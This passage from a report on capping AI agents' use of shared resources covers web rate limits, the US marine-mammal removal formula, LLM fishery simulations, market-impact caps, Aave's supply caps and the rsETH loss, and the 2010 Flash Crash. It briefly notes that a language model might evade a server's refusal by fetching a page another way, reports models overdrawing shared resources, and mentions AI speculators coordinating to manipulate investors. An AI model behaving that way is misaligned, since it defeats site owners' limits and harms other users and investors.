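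The size of the increase also matters. One extra request a second is 5% of this server's capacity, but half the capacity of a server that can handle only two. If 100 agents follow the rule at once, their combined rate rises by 100 requests a second every second. The deployer should therefore use a small increment on small sites and keep an absolute ceiling on the rate.

### Signals that websites already send

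MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, has a setting called maxlag that lets bots adjust to the load on its database. A large wiki keeps several copies of its database, and under heavy load the copies fall behind the original. If a bot attaches maxlag=5 to a request, the wiki should refuse the request when the copies are more than five seconds behind. The bot then waits and tries again. Five seconds is the usual value, and a lower one makes the bot pause sooner. A bot can use the same value on every wiki, and its request rate will still vary with how busy each wiki is. The setting measures only the state of the database, so it won't slow a bot when the servers are idle but no reviewer is free to check the bot's edits.

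Search engines use feedback that requires no action from site owners. Google's crawler fetches more pages from a site that responds quickly and fewer from one that slows down or returns errors.

Any website can also send a standard refusal. Code 429 means the client has sent too many requests, and code 503 means the service is temporarily unavailable. Either can come with a "Retry-After" value, such as 120 seconds. Without one, a well-designed client waits one second, then two, four and eight, adding a random amount each time so that many clients don't all retry at once. For an AI agent, the software that sends the requests should enforce the wait, because a language model might respond to the refusal by trying to get the page another way.

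### When feedback fails

Feedback works badly when the signal is late. If the agent in the earlier example learns of a slowdown only after ten seconds, it will by then be sending 30 requests a second to a server that can handle 20, and about 50 unanswered requests will have piled up. Bots often arrive in short bursts, according to the Museums Association's *AI scraper bots are disrupting online collections, report finds* (2025), so a check once a minute can miss the damage. Caches can also hide a problem, because a cached page loads quickly even when the main server is overloaded. A museum that pays for bandwidth may not learn what the bots cost it until the monthly bill arrives.

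Feedback also depends on clients obeying it. If a crawler keeps sending 18 requests a second to a server that can handle 20, an agent that follows the halving rule is left with 2. Many bots also disguise themselves as people, which distorts the measurements. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that Wikimedia first counted a rise in visits in May and June as human, and later traced much of it to bots built to evade detection.

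Site owners who can't tell well-behaved bots from disruptive ones may block both. COAR noted that some repositories have blocked all automated access, including the indexing services that help researchers find their papers. It later published advice on limiting the damage, and Goldenberg-Hart's *Dealing with AI Bots* quotes COAR's conclusion that there is no "silver bullet".

The worst case is a resource that seems healthy until it collapses, like a server running out of memory. Under the shared allowance of calls described in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, every call works as usual until the allowance runs out. Fisheries can fail in a similar way. When the remaining fish gather in a few places, boats keep making good catches while the population shrinks. An agent that waits for its own catch to fall would react too late, so its limit has to be based on an estimate of the stock.

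### The US limit on marine mammal deaths

The United States has used such an estimate since the 1990s to judge how many whales, dolphins, seals and other marine mammals people can kill, mostly by accident in fishing gear, without preventing a population from recovering. A 1994 amendment to the Marine Mammal Protection Act defines the limit, called potential biological removal:

limit = N_min × ½ R_max × F_r

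N_min is a minimum estimate of the population. R_max is the highest yearly growth rate the population could achieve, which the government assumes to be 4% for most whales and dolphins. F_r is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1. For a population of at least 1,000 dolphins with a recovery factor of 0.5, the limit is:

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 animals a year

The formula uses half of R_max because populations grow at their highest rate only when they are small and food is plentiful. In the standard model, the growth rate falls steadily to zero as the population approaches the largest size its habitat can support. If the habitat can support 2,000 animals, a population of 1,000 grows by 2%, or 20 animals, a year. At 500 or 1,500, it would grow by only 15. Killing 20 a year would hold the population at 1,000, while killing 10 would let it grow.

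Uncertainty lowers the limit through N_min, which government scientists normally set at the 20th percentile of the population estimate. The true population has about an 80% chance of exceeding that figure. Suppose two surveys each give a best estimate of 1,200 dolphins, but one has a standard error of 20% and the other 80%. The minimum estimates are about 1,016 and 664, and the limits are 10.2 and 6.6 animals. The poorer survey therefore cuts the fishing industry's allowance by about a third, which gives the industry a reason to support a better one.

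The recovery factor adjusts the limit for a population's fragility. It is usually 0.1 for an endangered population and 0.5 for one that is threatened, depleted or of unknown status, and it can be as high as 1 for a population known to be healthy. With a minimum population of 1,000, these values would give limits of 2, 10 and 20 animals. In simulations that the biologist Paul Wade published in 1998, a limit based on the 20th percentile gave populations about a 95% chance of staying at, or recovering to, their most productive size.

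The limit covers deaths from all human causes together, so one fishing boat can't use it as its own allowance. If deaths exceed the limit, the government may convene fishers, scientists and conservationists to plan a reduction, but fishing doesn't automatically stop. This process would be too slow for a server crash or a market panic.

This formula was not designed for AI agents, and its growth term makes sense only for resources that regrow. The other two terms are easier to apply to other resources. For a website, a deployer could start from the spare capacity during busy hours rather than average spare capacity, then multiply that figure by a small fraction if the owner would need days to repair a crash.

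### Language-model agents and renewable resources

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim to test whether AI agents limit their own use of a shared resource. In one scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton maximum, and the lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons.

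The lake starts with 100 tons of fish, and whatever is left after each month's catch doubles, so the group can take 50 tons a month forever. If it takes 60, the remaining 40 tons grow back to only 80. After a second catch of 60, the remaining 20 tons grow to 40, and the third month's catch empties the lake. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

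Piatti and colleagues ran each scenario five times per model and counted the runs in which the resource lasted twelve months. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 53.3% of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo at 40%. Most models failed in every run. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3%. Agents did better when the prompt told them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, which suggests that many failures came from not thinking ahead.

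Later experiments changed the rules as well as the models, so their survival rates are not directly comparable. The table shows the share of runs in which the resource lasted to the end.

| Experiment | Model | Condition | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovSim (2024) | GPT-4o | Five agents with the same instructions | 53.3% |
| GovSim (2024) | GPT-4o | A greedy newcomer joins | 33.3% |
| Random regrowth (2026) | GPT-4o | No leader | 0% |
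| Random regrowth (2026) | GPT-4o | Elected leaders | 63% |
| Minimum catch (2026) | GPT-5.4 Mini | Enough fish for everyone | 100% |
| Minimum catch (2026) | GPT-5.4 Mini | Too few fish for everyone | 0% |
| Unequal power (2026) | GPT-5 | Four equal agents | 100% |
| Unequal power (2026) | GPT-5 | One agent chooses last, with the same cap as the others | 100% |
| Unequal power (2026) | GPT-5 | One agent chooses last, with no cap | 0% |

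*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with random regrowth. Candidates proposed a fishing policy and the group voted, but each agent still chose its own catch. Much of the benefit probably came from the candidates' instructions, since some candidates were told to value the group's welfare. Without any election, a permanent leader told to do the same kept the fishery from collapsing in 90% of runs, while one told to outdo the others never did.

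Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models in a fishery where each of five agents needs seven units of fish a round. An agent that falls short must use its savings and drops out when they run out. When the lake could supply everyone, it lasted all twelve rounds in 72.5% of runs. Results varied widely by model, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeding in 60% of its runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. Groups running Mistral Large 3 always preserved the lake, but on average fewer than two of their five agents were left at the end.

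When the lake could sustainably supply only 28 of the 35 units needed each round, the overall survival rate fell to 20%. Letting the agents write and vote on their own rules hardly helped. But with a shared reserve of 100 units, 27.5% of groups got through all twelve rounds with no agent running out of food, compared with 2.5% of groups that had rules but no reserve.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, found a similar turning point. Four agents drew electricity from a shared reserve that refilled itself. They were told to keep their own supply running and could not communicate. Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 agents all preserved the reserve as long as demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 10% or 20% above that rate, all three overdrew the reserve, which later reduced their own supply. They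 could have avoided this by cutting their demand. A calculation showed that even self-interested users would sustain the reserve if they gave enough weight to the future.

These results suggest that some newer models can share a plentiful resource but often fail to restrain themselves when it runs short. The experiments used small groups, few runs per model and mostly small or older models, so stronger models may do better. Even so, a deployer should not rely on an agent's restraint in a fragile environment.

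*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tests a cap directly in an experiment on unequal power. Four agents share a pool of 120 dollars, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to 120 dollars. Each agent can normally take up to 30 dollars a round. GPT-5 groups survived every run when the agent that chose last had this cap, but lasted fewer than four rounds on average when it could take everything left. GPT-4o-mini groups collapsed in the first round when one agent had no cap, even though the model chose a sustainable amount in all 50 test questions.

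However, GPT-4o-mini groups with an agent choosing last never survived, even when the 30-dollar cap applied to that agent. Four agents that each take 30 dollars empty the pool in one round, so a fixed cap at that level works only if the agents also hold back. A limit scaled to the pool would not depend on their restraint. If each agent could take at most one eighth of the current pool, the four together could take at most half, and the pool would always grow back to at least its previous size.

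## Turning the measurement into a cap

A cap is the largest action whose expected effect stays within the tolerance. To find it, a deployer takes the formula that predicts an action's effect from its size, sets the effect equal to the tolerance, and solves for the size. The calculation is simple, but small errors in the measurements produce large errors in the cap. Regulators and an online lending service have used caps tied to market size for years. None of their rules was written for AI agents, but caps on agents could fail in the same ways theirs have.

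### Solving the formulas for size

The square-root law predicts a price impact of c × σ × √(Q/V). If T is the tolerance, the largest order that stays within it is:

Q = V × (T / (c × σ))²

The table applies this formula to the two invented markets used earlier to compare price impact. The tolerance is 0.1% and c is again 0.84.

| | Large market | Small market |
|---|---|---|
| Daily volume (V) | 1 billion dollars | 200,000 dollars |
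| Daily volatility (σ) | 2% | 8% |
| T / (c × σ) | 0.0595 | 0.0149 |
| Cap (Q) | about 3.5 million dollars | about 44 dollars |
| Cap as a share of daily volume | 0.35% | 0.022% |

The large market's cap is 80,000 times the small market's. Its trading volume is 5,000 times as large, and its volatility is a quarter as high, which raises the cap by another factor of 16 because the formula squares volatility. A cap on the participation rate alone would miss the effect of volatility. At 1% of daily volume, the predicted impact is 0.17% in the large market and 0.67% in the small one.

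The square also magnifies errors, so a deployer who estimates volatility at half its true level sets the cap four times too high. In the small market, a c of 1 gives a cap of 31 dollars, and Vasaikar's corrected value of 0.34 gives 270 dollars. The cap is even more sensitive to the exponent. If impact grows with the 0.39 power of the order's size, as it did in the simulated order book without replenishment, the cap drops to about 4 dollars. A thin market doesn't produce enough data to choose between 4 dollars and 270, so the agent should not trade there unless the environment operator agrees.

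The calculation is safer for a constant-product pool, because it needs no statistical estimate. A buyer who adds a fraction f to the dollar reserve multiplies the price by (1 + f)², so the largest permitted fraction is:

f = √(1 + T) − 1

A tolerance of 1% gives a cap of about 0.5% of the reserve, or roughly 1,000 dollars in a pool that holds 200,000. For small tolerances, the cap as a share of the reserve is close to half the tolerance, so doubling the tolerance roughly doubles the cap.

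The queue formula for reviewers and servers can be turned round in the same way:

extra arrivals allowed = 1 / (current average time) − 1 / (longest average time allowed)

If a project takes 0.5 weeks to deal with a submission and its maintainers would accept 0.6 weeks, the agent may add 1/0.5 − 1/0.6 ≈ 0.33 submissions a week, or one every three weeks. If a server responds in 0.2 seconds and its owner would accept 0.24 seconds, the agent may send 0.83 requests a second. Both examples allow a 20% longer wait, which gives the agent one sixth of the spare capacity if the queue model is accurate.

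### Why the cap has to cover a period

Splitting an order hardly reduces its impact, so a cap on each individual order would give little protection. If an agent sent 100 orders of 44 dollars in a day, their combined impact would be ten times the tolerance. The problem is worse in the pool, where 100 purchases that each raise the price by 1% together multiply it by 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, if nobody trades against them.

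The cap should apply to the time the market needs to recover, even though the formula uses daily volume. Suppose a price needs 20 trading days to recover. An agent that buys 44 dollars' worth on each of those days spends about 890 dollars, and its impact is √20, or about 4.5, times the tolerance. To stay within the tolerance, it could buy only 44 dollars' worth in total over the 20 days. A daily cap would be almost meaningless on Manifold, where much of a price shift can last for two months.

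The software should apply the cap to the last 24 hours rather than to each calendar day. Otherwise, an agent could use its whole allowance just before midnight and again just after. The software should also add purchases and sales together. If it subtracted one from the other, an agent could buy a million dollars' worth of shares, sell them an hour later and appear to have used none of its allowance.

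### US rules tied to market size

Several American rules already link a trader's limit to the size of the market. They apply to companies, insiders and speculators, regardless of what software places the orders.

| Rule | What it limits | Limit | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-18 | A company's purchases of its own shares | 25% of average daily volume, per day | Investors, against a company that props up its own share price |
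| Rule 144 | Resales by insiders over three months | 1% of all shares or one week's average volume, whichever is greater | Buyers, against a large sale to the public without the usual disclosures |
| Federal limits on commodity futures | A speculator's holding shortly before delivery | At most 25% of the deliverable supply | Other traders, against someone who corners the market |

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) calculates the average for Rule 10b-18 over the four calendar weeks before the week of the purchase. Compliance is voluntary. A company that meets all the conditions on a given day is protected from manipulation charges based solely on the manner, timing, price and amount of its purchases. If it breaks any condition, it loses the protection for all of that day's purchases.

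The conditions also cover price and timing. A company may not pay more than the highest independent bid or the last independent price, whichever is higher. It may not make the first trade of the day or buy in the last 10 minutes, or the last 30 minutes for less actively traded shares. These conditions matter because 25% of volume is a lot. For a share with a daily volatility of 2%, the square-root law predicts an impact of about 0.8%, though the law is less reliable when trades make up this much of the volume. Under the price condition, the company can match prices other people have set but can't lead the price upwards. A deployer could easily give a trading agent the same condition.

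Once a week, the company may make a large block purchase instead of keeping to the 25% limit. It must leave that block out when it calculates average volume, so the purchase doesn't raise its future limits. Its ordinary purchases stay in the average.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Want More Public Companies?* (2026) argues that the volume limit restricts small companies most, because their purchases soon reach it. A scaled limit is partly meant to do this, though it does put those companies at a disadvantage. The article also objects that the conditions make a company's orders easy to recognise, so high-frequency traders can buy first and sell to the company at a higher price. An agent that always trades exactly its cap at the same hour would have the same problem. To be less predictable, it can vary the timing and stay below the cap on most days.

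Rule 144 takes the greater of two measures, so a burst of trading raises the amount that insiders may sell. Using the greater measure suits a rule meant to separate ordinary resales from disguised public offerings, but it would be wrong for protecting a thin market, where the burst may be over before the sale begins. The SEC's 2026 agenda lists a planned proposal on the Rule 144 safe harbour, so the figures may change.

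Deliverable supply is the amount of a commodity that sellers could realistically deliver under the contract, such as wheat of the right grade in the right warehouses. A trader who holds contracts for more than that amount can set the price. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, writes each limit into its rules as a number of contracts and revises it from time to time, so a speculator can't raise the limit by trading more. Of the three measures in the table, deliverable supply is the hardest to inflate, because someone would have to put more wheat into the warehouses.

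### How advisers calculated Aave's caps

Aave is a lending service that runs as software on several blockchains. Users deposit tokens and borrow other tokens against them. If a deposit loses too much value, outside traders called liquidators repay the loan, take the deposit at a discount and usually sell it. When the deposit is large and its market is thin, selling it would push the price down so far that liquidators would lose money, so they don't repay the loan. The people who lent the borrowed tokens then bear the loss, which Aave calls bad debt.

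Aave sets a supply cap on total deposits and a borrow cap on total loans for each token. These caps apply to all users together and do not limit trades, but they are the closest existing example of a routinely recalculated scaled limit, because Aave's advisers derive them from how much selling a market can absorb.

The risk firm Gauntlet calculated several bounds and used the smallest. In its conservative version for ordinary tokens, the bounds were 30% of the token's supply on that blockchain, the amount of the token that would move its price on decentralised exchanges by 25%, and the amount an attacker would need to break even. A looser version included half the average daily trading volume.

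The attack behind the third bound works as follows. Somebody buys a token until its price has risen steeply, deposits the tokens at the new price, borrows as much as Aave allows and never repays. The attacker breaks even when the average purchase price, divided by the final price, equals the share of a deposit's value that Aave lends. Gauntlet kept its exact bounds secret for security reasons, but the calculation is easy for a single constant-product pool. A buyer who adds a fraction f to the dollar reserve pays 1 + f times the starting price on average and leaves the price at (1 + f)² times its start, so the ratio is 1/(1 + f). If Aave lends 80% of a deposit's value, the attacker breaks even at f = 25%, having bought 20% of the pool's tokens. If Aave lends 50%, the attacker needs half of the tokens. In general, the supply cap has to stay below this share of the pool's tokens:

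1 − (share of the deposit's value that Aave lends)

Unlike the other two bounds, this one depends on what someone could gain by misusing the market. An agent's deployer might need a similar bound if outsiders can profit by provoking the agent into a large trade.

Chaos Labs, another adviser, started from the existing cap. It assumed an extreme fall in the token's price (50% for small tokens, 35% for medium ones and 15% for the largest) and calculated how much collateral liquidators would have to sell. If they could sell 1.4 times that amount at a profit, the new cap was 1.4 times the old one. The firm raised a cap to at most double its previous level at a time, advised waiting at least two weeks between changes to watch how users behaved, and kept each cap below half of the token's supply on the network.

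Chaos Labs' later *Supply Cap Methodology* sets caps based on a stated tolerance for losses. The firm simulated past crashes at different levels of deposits to find the highest cap that kept Aave's losses under $400,000, which was 0.1% of an emergency fund. One user asked whether a percentage of a fund of volatile tokens was the right basis, since the tolerance would shift with their prices. Chaos Labs replied that the figure was a cautious start and that the community could raise it.

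Ceilings also came under pressure, because someone always wants to deposit more, while the people who would bear a loss don't yet know it would fall on them. An earlier vote had set an informal ceiling of 75% of supply for a popular type of token that represents deposited cryptocurrency. In August 2024, ACI's *Increase Community Preference For Supply Cap Limits* (2024) proposed a higher one, and it passed.

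### Automatic updates

By early 2025, staff were adjusting the caps by hand, with 178 changes in about four months. They could double a cap every three days and cut it to any value. Aave DAO's *Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Activation*, which passed almost unanimously in February 2025, let software from Chaos Labs make the changes under tighter rules. The software could raise a cap by at most 30%, at least three days after the last change. Increases were allowed only if users had nearly filled the cap for a full day and a simulation indicated that the increase was safe. The software could lower a cap if a weekly simulation indicated that the current level was too risky, and it halved any cap that had gone largely unused for at least 90% of a month. Staff kept control of the caps on speculative tokens.

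The system went live on one blockchain on February 25, 2025, and then spread to two more, according to hvax.eth's *Caps Risk Oracle Activation on Base, Avalanche*. Chaos Labs' *Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Constraint Specification* (2025) reports that by mid-May the system had made 140 updates to markets with more than $3.5 billion in deposits.

If a cap can rise by at most 30% at a time, ten increases can still multiply it by nearly 14 in about a month. Ten doublings would multiply it by more than 1,000. Limiting each increase therefore only gives people more time to notice a mistake, and an absolute ceiling is needed to stop the growth if nobody does.

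### The loss at Aave in April 2026

In early April 2026 Chaos Labs announced that it was leaving Aave, saying it had done the work at a loss for three years and disagreed with Aave about how to manage risk. Its software published no updates after April 8, according to LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026). LlamaRisk, Aave's other adviser, took over and went back to setting caps by hand. It criticised the software as a closed system that nobody else could check, and pointed to a related price feed that had malfunctioned in March, costing borrowers about $1.03 million. LlamaRisk was asking for a larger budget to build a replacement, so it had an interest in criticising the old system. But the episode shows a weakness of scaled limits, which stay fixed at their last level when nobody updates them.

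On April 18 an attacker forged a message to a bridge, a system that moves tokens between blockchains. The bridge released 116,500 rsETH, tokens that represent claims on deposited ether, Ethereum's currency. The attacker deposited 89,567 of these tokens at Aave and borrowed about $193 million, nearly all of it in ether. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report* (2026) put the possible bad debt at $123.7 million if all rsETH holders shared the loss, and $230.1 million if only those on the secondary blockchains did.

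Aave's software worked as designed, and the deposits stayed under the caps. About 85 minutes passed between the theft and the start of the freeze on rsETH. Stopping the automation probably made little difference, since it waited at least three days between changes. The weakness was the unused room between actual deposits and the cap, which honest users did not need that day and much of which the attacker filled at once.

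Three days later, *Automated Supply Cap Updater* (gnarvaja, 2026) proposed keeping each cap about 3% above current deposits. Software would raise the cap as deposits grew, at most once an hour and never above a ceiling set by vote. A calculation in the same discussion estimated that this would have limited the attacker to depositing 15,000 rsETH instead of 53,800 on the main Ethereum market, and 715 instead of 36,000 on Arbitrum, a secondary blockchain.

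Those estimates look somewhat optimistic. At least one hourly increase would have fallen within the 85 minutes, so a patient attacker could have deposited about twice as much. Hourly steps of 3% also double a cap in a day, so over three days the proposal would let a cap grow much faster than the old limit of 30% did. Robby Greenfield, who supported the idea, warned in a reply that automated depositors might fill each increase just to trigger the next. In the thread *rsETH incident* (2026), other users wanted a limit on how much anybody could borrow in each time slot. One objected to per-address limits because an attacker can always use more addresses.

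LlamaRisk chose wider margins when it cut dozens of caps on April 24. *Risk Stewards* (2026) reports that LlamaRisk left room for deposits of most collateral tokens to grow by 50% to 75%. It wanted to be able to restore an old cap in one step if deposits returned. Staff could at most double a cap in each step, so this works only for cuts of up to half. Several cuts were much deeper. The cap for one token on the Base blockchain fell from 5,000 to 500, which would take four doublings to undo.

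Later changes also mixed cautious increases with steep cuts. In June LlamaRisk proposed raising one cap by 30% and cutting another from 2,000 to 150. On August 7 it recommended doubling one cap and reducing another by 75% in a single step. On August 18 it proposed a cap of 1,800 for a token with deposits of 1,752, which left a margin close to gnarvaja's.

### The crash of May 6, 2010

Aave's caps failed because they were too high. A limit can also fail because trading inflates the measurement used to set it. The best-known example comes from the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Conventional trading software placed the orders, and no AI agent was involved.

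According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, an investment firm started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". This was a scaled limit on the participation rate, and it might have been reasonable in a calm market. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the same firm had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, partly by hand, over about five hours. This time the sale took about 20 minutes.

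Prices had been falling all day because of fears about European government debt, and unfilled buy orders had shrunk from about $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the selling program's first contracts. They don't hold large positions for long, so they soon began to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of all volume, while reducing their holdings by about 2,000. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported.

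In one 14-second stretch, the high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. By then the waiting buy orders had shrunk to $58 million. The E-mini had lost 5% in under five minutes when the exchange's safeguards paused trading for five seconds. Prices then began to recover and by 3:08 were almost back to their earlier level. In the meantime, more than 20,000 trades in other securities had gone through at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier.

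Gary Gensler, then the CFTC's chairman, explained the error in Euromoney's *Securities trading*. The sale needed buyers willing to hold the contracts for more than a few seconds, but volume also counted every resale. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the short-term intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the program set out to sell.

A simple model shows how such a rule can feed on itself. Suppose other people's ordinary trading comes to B contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells leads to m trades, counting the sale itself. If the program always sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, its sales settle at:

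0.09 × B / (1 − 0.09 × m)

If nobody resells (m = 1), the program sells about 10% of B each minute. If each contract changes hands five times, the program sells 16%. Once m passes 11, its sales keep growing every minute. The rule is flawed because its formula doesn't include the number of lasting buyers.

The firm denied causing the crash. The regulators did not name it, but news reports identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes the firm's statement that its trades made up only about 1% of the day's volume, that the market normally absorbs such trades easily, and that the price rose during part of the sale. The exchange also defended the firm in a reply that Misunderstood Finance (2010) reproduces, describing the orders as legitimate hedging and putting them at 1.3% of the day's volume and less than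 9% of the volume while the program ran.

They have a point about the cause. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, while all the longer-term investors who were selling had sold about 80,000. Researchers also disagree about how aggressive the program's orders were. The data firm Nanex argued that none of them demanded an immediate trade, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half did.

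The percentages are a weaker defence, because both are shares of a volume that the crash had inflated. With a daily volatility of 2%, the square-root formula predicts that selling 1.3% of the day's volume would move the price by about 0.2%. Even if the program caused only a small part of the 5% fall, its rule would not have slowed its selling as the buyers disappeared.

### Combining the measurements

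A deployer can protect against one bad measurement by calculating a cap from each of several measurements and using the smallest, as Gauntlet did. This helps only if the measurements go wrong for different reasons. Daily volume and the previous minute's volume would both have misled the program in 2010, but the order book showed buyers leaving. The order book can also mislead, because traders can place large orders and cancel them before anyone accepts them. If the deployer uses the smaller of the caps based on volume and the order book, an outsider who wants to raise an agent's cap would have to inflate both measurements and keep them inflated.

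Each input should also be a cautious estimate, just as the limit on marine mammal deaths uses a low estimate of the population. The table shows a calculation for a hypothetical share with a tolerance of 0.5%. The share's average daily volume is 200,000 dollars, but on one day in five it trades less than 60,000 dollars. Its volatility is usually 8% but reached 12% last month.

| Bound | Inputs | Result |
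|---|---|---|
| Square-root formula, typical values | V = 200,000 dollars, σ = 8%, c = 0.84 | 1,107 dollars |
| Square-root formula, cautious values | V = 60,000 dollars, σ = 12%, c = 1 | 104 dollars |
| 1% of volume on a quiet day | V = 60,000 dollars | 600 dollars |
| Order book now | Amount that would move the price by 0.5% | 300 dollars |
| Absolute ceiling | Set by the deployer | 10,000 dollars |

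The deployer would leave out the first row and set the cap at 104 dollars. None of the three cautious inputs is extreme, but together they reduce the cap to about a tenth of what the typical values give. This is a real drawback, and a deployer who finds the cap too low can pay for better data. The ceiling has no effect in a market this small.

The volume figure should leave out the agent's own trades and cover several weeks, preferably as a median, so that one day of heavy trading barely changes it. A newly created token such as LOBSTAR has no such history, so it belongs in the smallest size class. Similarly, if a community lets an agent post one message for every 50 from members, the software has to leave out messages from other agents, or two agents could keep raising each other's allowance.

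### Raising the cap slowly and cutting it at once

Whenever the deployer repeats the measurements, the new cap can follow one rule:

new cap = the smallest of (calculated cap, 1.3 × old cap, absolute ceiling)

The factor of 1.3 and the three-day wait between increases come from Aave's automation. They are only a starting point, since nobody has tested them for AI agents. Cuts take effect immediately and have no minimum size.

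If an agent's cap is 100 dollars and a surge of trading lifts the calculated figure to 5,000, the cap rises to 130, then 169, then 220, and would take about six weeks to reach 5,000. Most surges of attention end sooner. If the calculated figure instead drops to 40 dollars, the cap falls to 40 dollars the same day. The halving rule for web requests also lowers the limit faster than it raises it. Both rules do this because other people can permanently lose money if a cap is too high for an hour, whereas the deployer loses some trades if it is too low for a few weeks.

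However, a false alarm takes a long time to undo. If a faulty data feed reports almost no volume and the cap falls by 90%, restoring it takes nine increases over nearly four weeks. Aave kept staff who could move a cap faster than the software could, and a deployer can do the same for an agent. The person who overrides the rule should first check the measurement against a second source, and the agent should have no way to request or trigger an override.

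## Dividing the limit when many agents act at once

If 1,000 agents are each capped at 0.1% of a share's daily volume and all sell up to the cap on the same day, they sell as much as the whole market normally trades. At a daily volatility of 2%, the square-root law predicts that one of these agents would move the price by about 0.05%. For all of them together it predicts an impact 32 times as large, though the law is unreliable when orders make up so much of the volume.

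In a market, one agent's purchase can cancel another's sale, so the total effect depends on how alike the agents act. Suppose N agents each buy or sell an amount q, and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' trades. The typical size of their combined net order is:

q × √(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

The same correlation, ρ, gives an effective number of independent agents, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). The average decision of that many independent agents would vary as much as the average decision of all N agents. The table uses 1,000 agents that each trade 0.1% of daily volume.

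| Correlation (ρ) | Typical net order, as a share of daily volume | Effective number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10.5% | 91 |
| 0.1 | 32% | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 2 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice by comparing two agents, more than triples the typical net order. In communities and on servers, agents' actions don't cancel out, because every message adds work. If 100 agents may each post one message for every 50 from members, the agents together can post twice as much as the members.

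### Splitting, numbers and similar reactions

Individual caps can fail when one deployer runs many agents under different accounts. Ten accounts with a cap of 44 dollars each allow 440 dollars of orders. The remedy is to apply a single cap to all of the deployer's accounts combined. American futures regulators do this for speculators by adding together the contracts in all accounts one person controls.

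Unrelated deployers can also exceed the tolerance together, even if every agent is honest and useful. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "competitive resource overreach", where each agent requests an amount that makes sense for it, but the requests add up to more than the resource can supply. Checking identities doesn't help because nobody is cheating, so somebody has to limit the total.

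Agents whose combined trades the market can absorb on an ordinary day can still cause a crash if they all react to the same event within minutes. In that case, varying the agents' timing and rules may help more than lowering each agent's cap. Agents might also coordinate on purpose. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise.

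### Do AI agents act alike?

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) asked three language models what to do with 300 shares after a fake headline about an accounting investigation. Two of the models sold every time and the third sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole position. Wang and Saxena then simulated hundreds of agents that responded as the models had, in a market about as deep as a thinly traded share's. When the agents were based on one of the models, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% of runs with 200 and every run with 300.

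Those 300 agents held 90,000 shares between them. The same market absorbed a gradual sale of 120,000 shares with a fall of only 2.6%. The agents did more damage because each sold everything in a single order and all the orders arrived within four minutes.

Limits on each agent reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Wang and Saxena capped every agent at 300 shares and stopped any agent that had lost 3%. With 400 agents, the average fall shrank from about 9.6% to 3.6%, but 6% of runs still crashed. Spreading the orders out helped up to a point. When each agent traded on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, the market crashed in 13% of runs with 400 agents and in 97% with 600. In a market five times as deep, with agents on the original schedule, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run.

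Agents that use different models may still behave much alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each decision that a gap between the price and the true value could explain, then compared what remained. The more capable two models were, the more closely their remaining behaviour matched, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. This is modest evidence, because seven models give only 21 overlapping pairs.

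Agents acting alike can help or harm a market, depending on their information. In simulated markets, Ross and colleagues found that adding agents brought prices closer to the true value when the agents' information was accurate. But when every agent read the same misleading commentary, prices in an all-agent market strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as prices in a market of random traders.

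The main evidence on the other side comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), in which language models repeated a classic herding experiment. Each participant can act on private information or follow the market's trend. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reports that the models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals. The models ignored their own information and followed the crowd, which is called a cascade, in up to 9% of their decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals.

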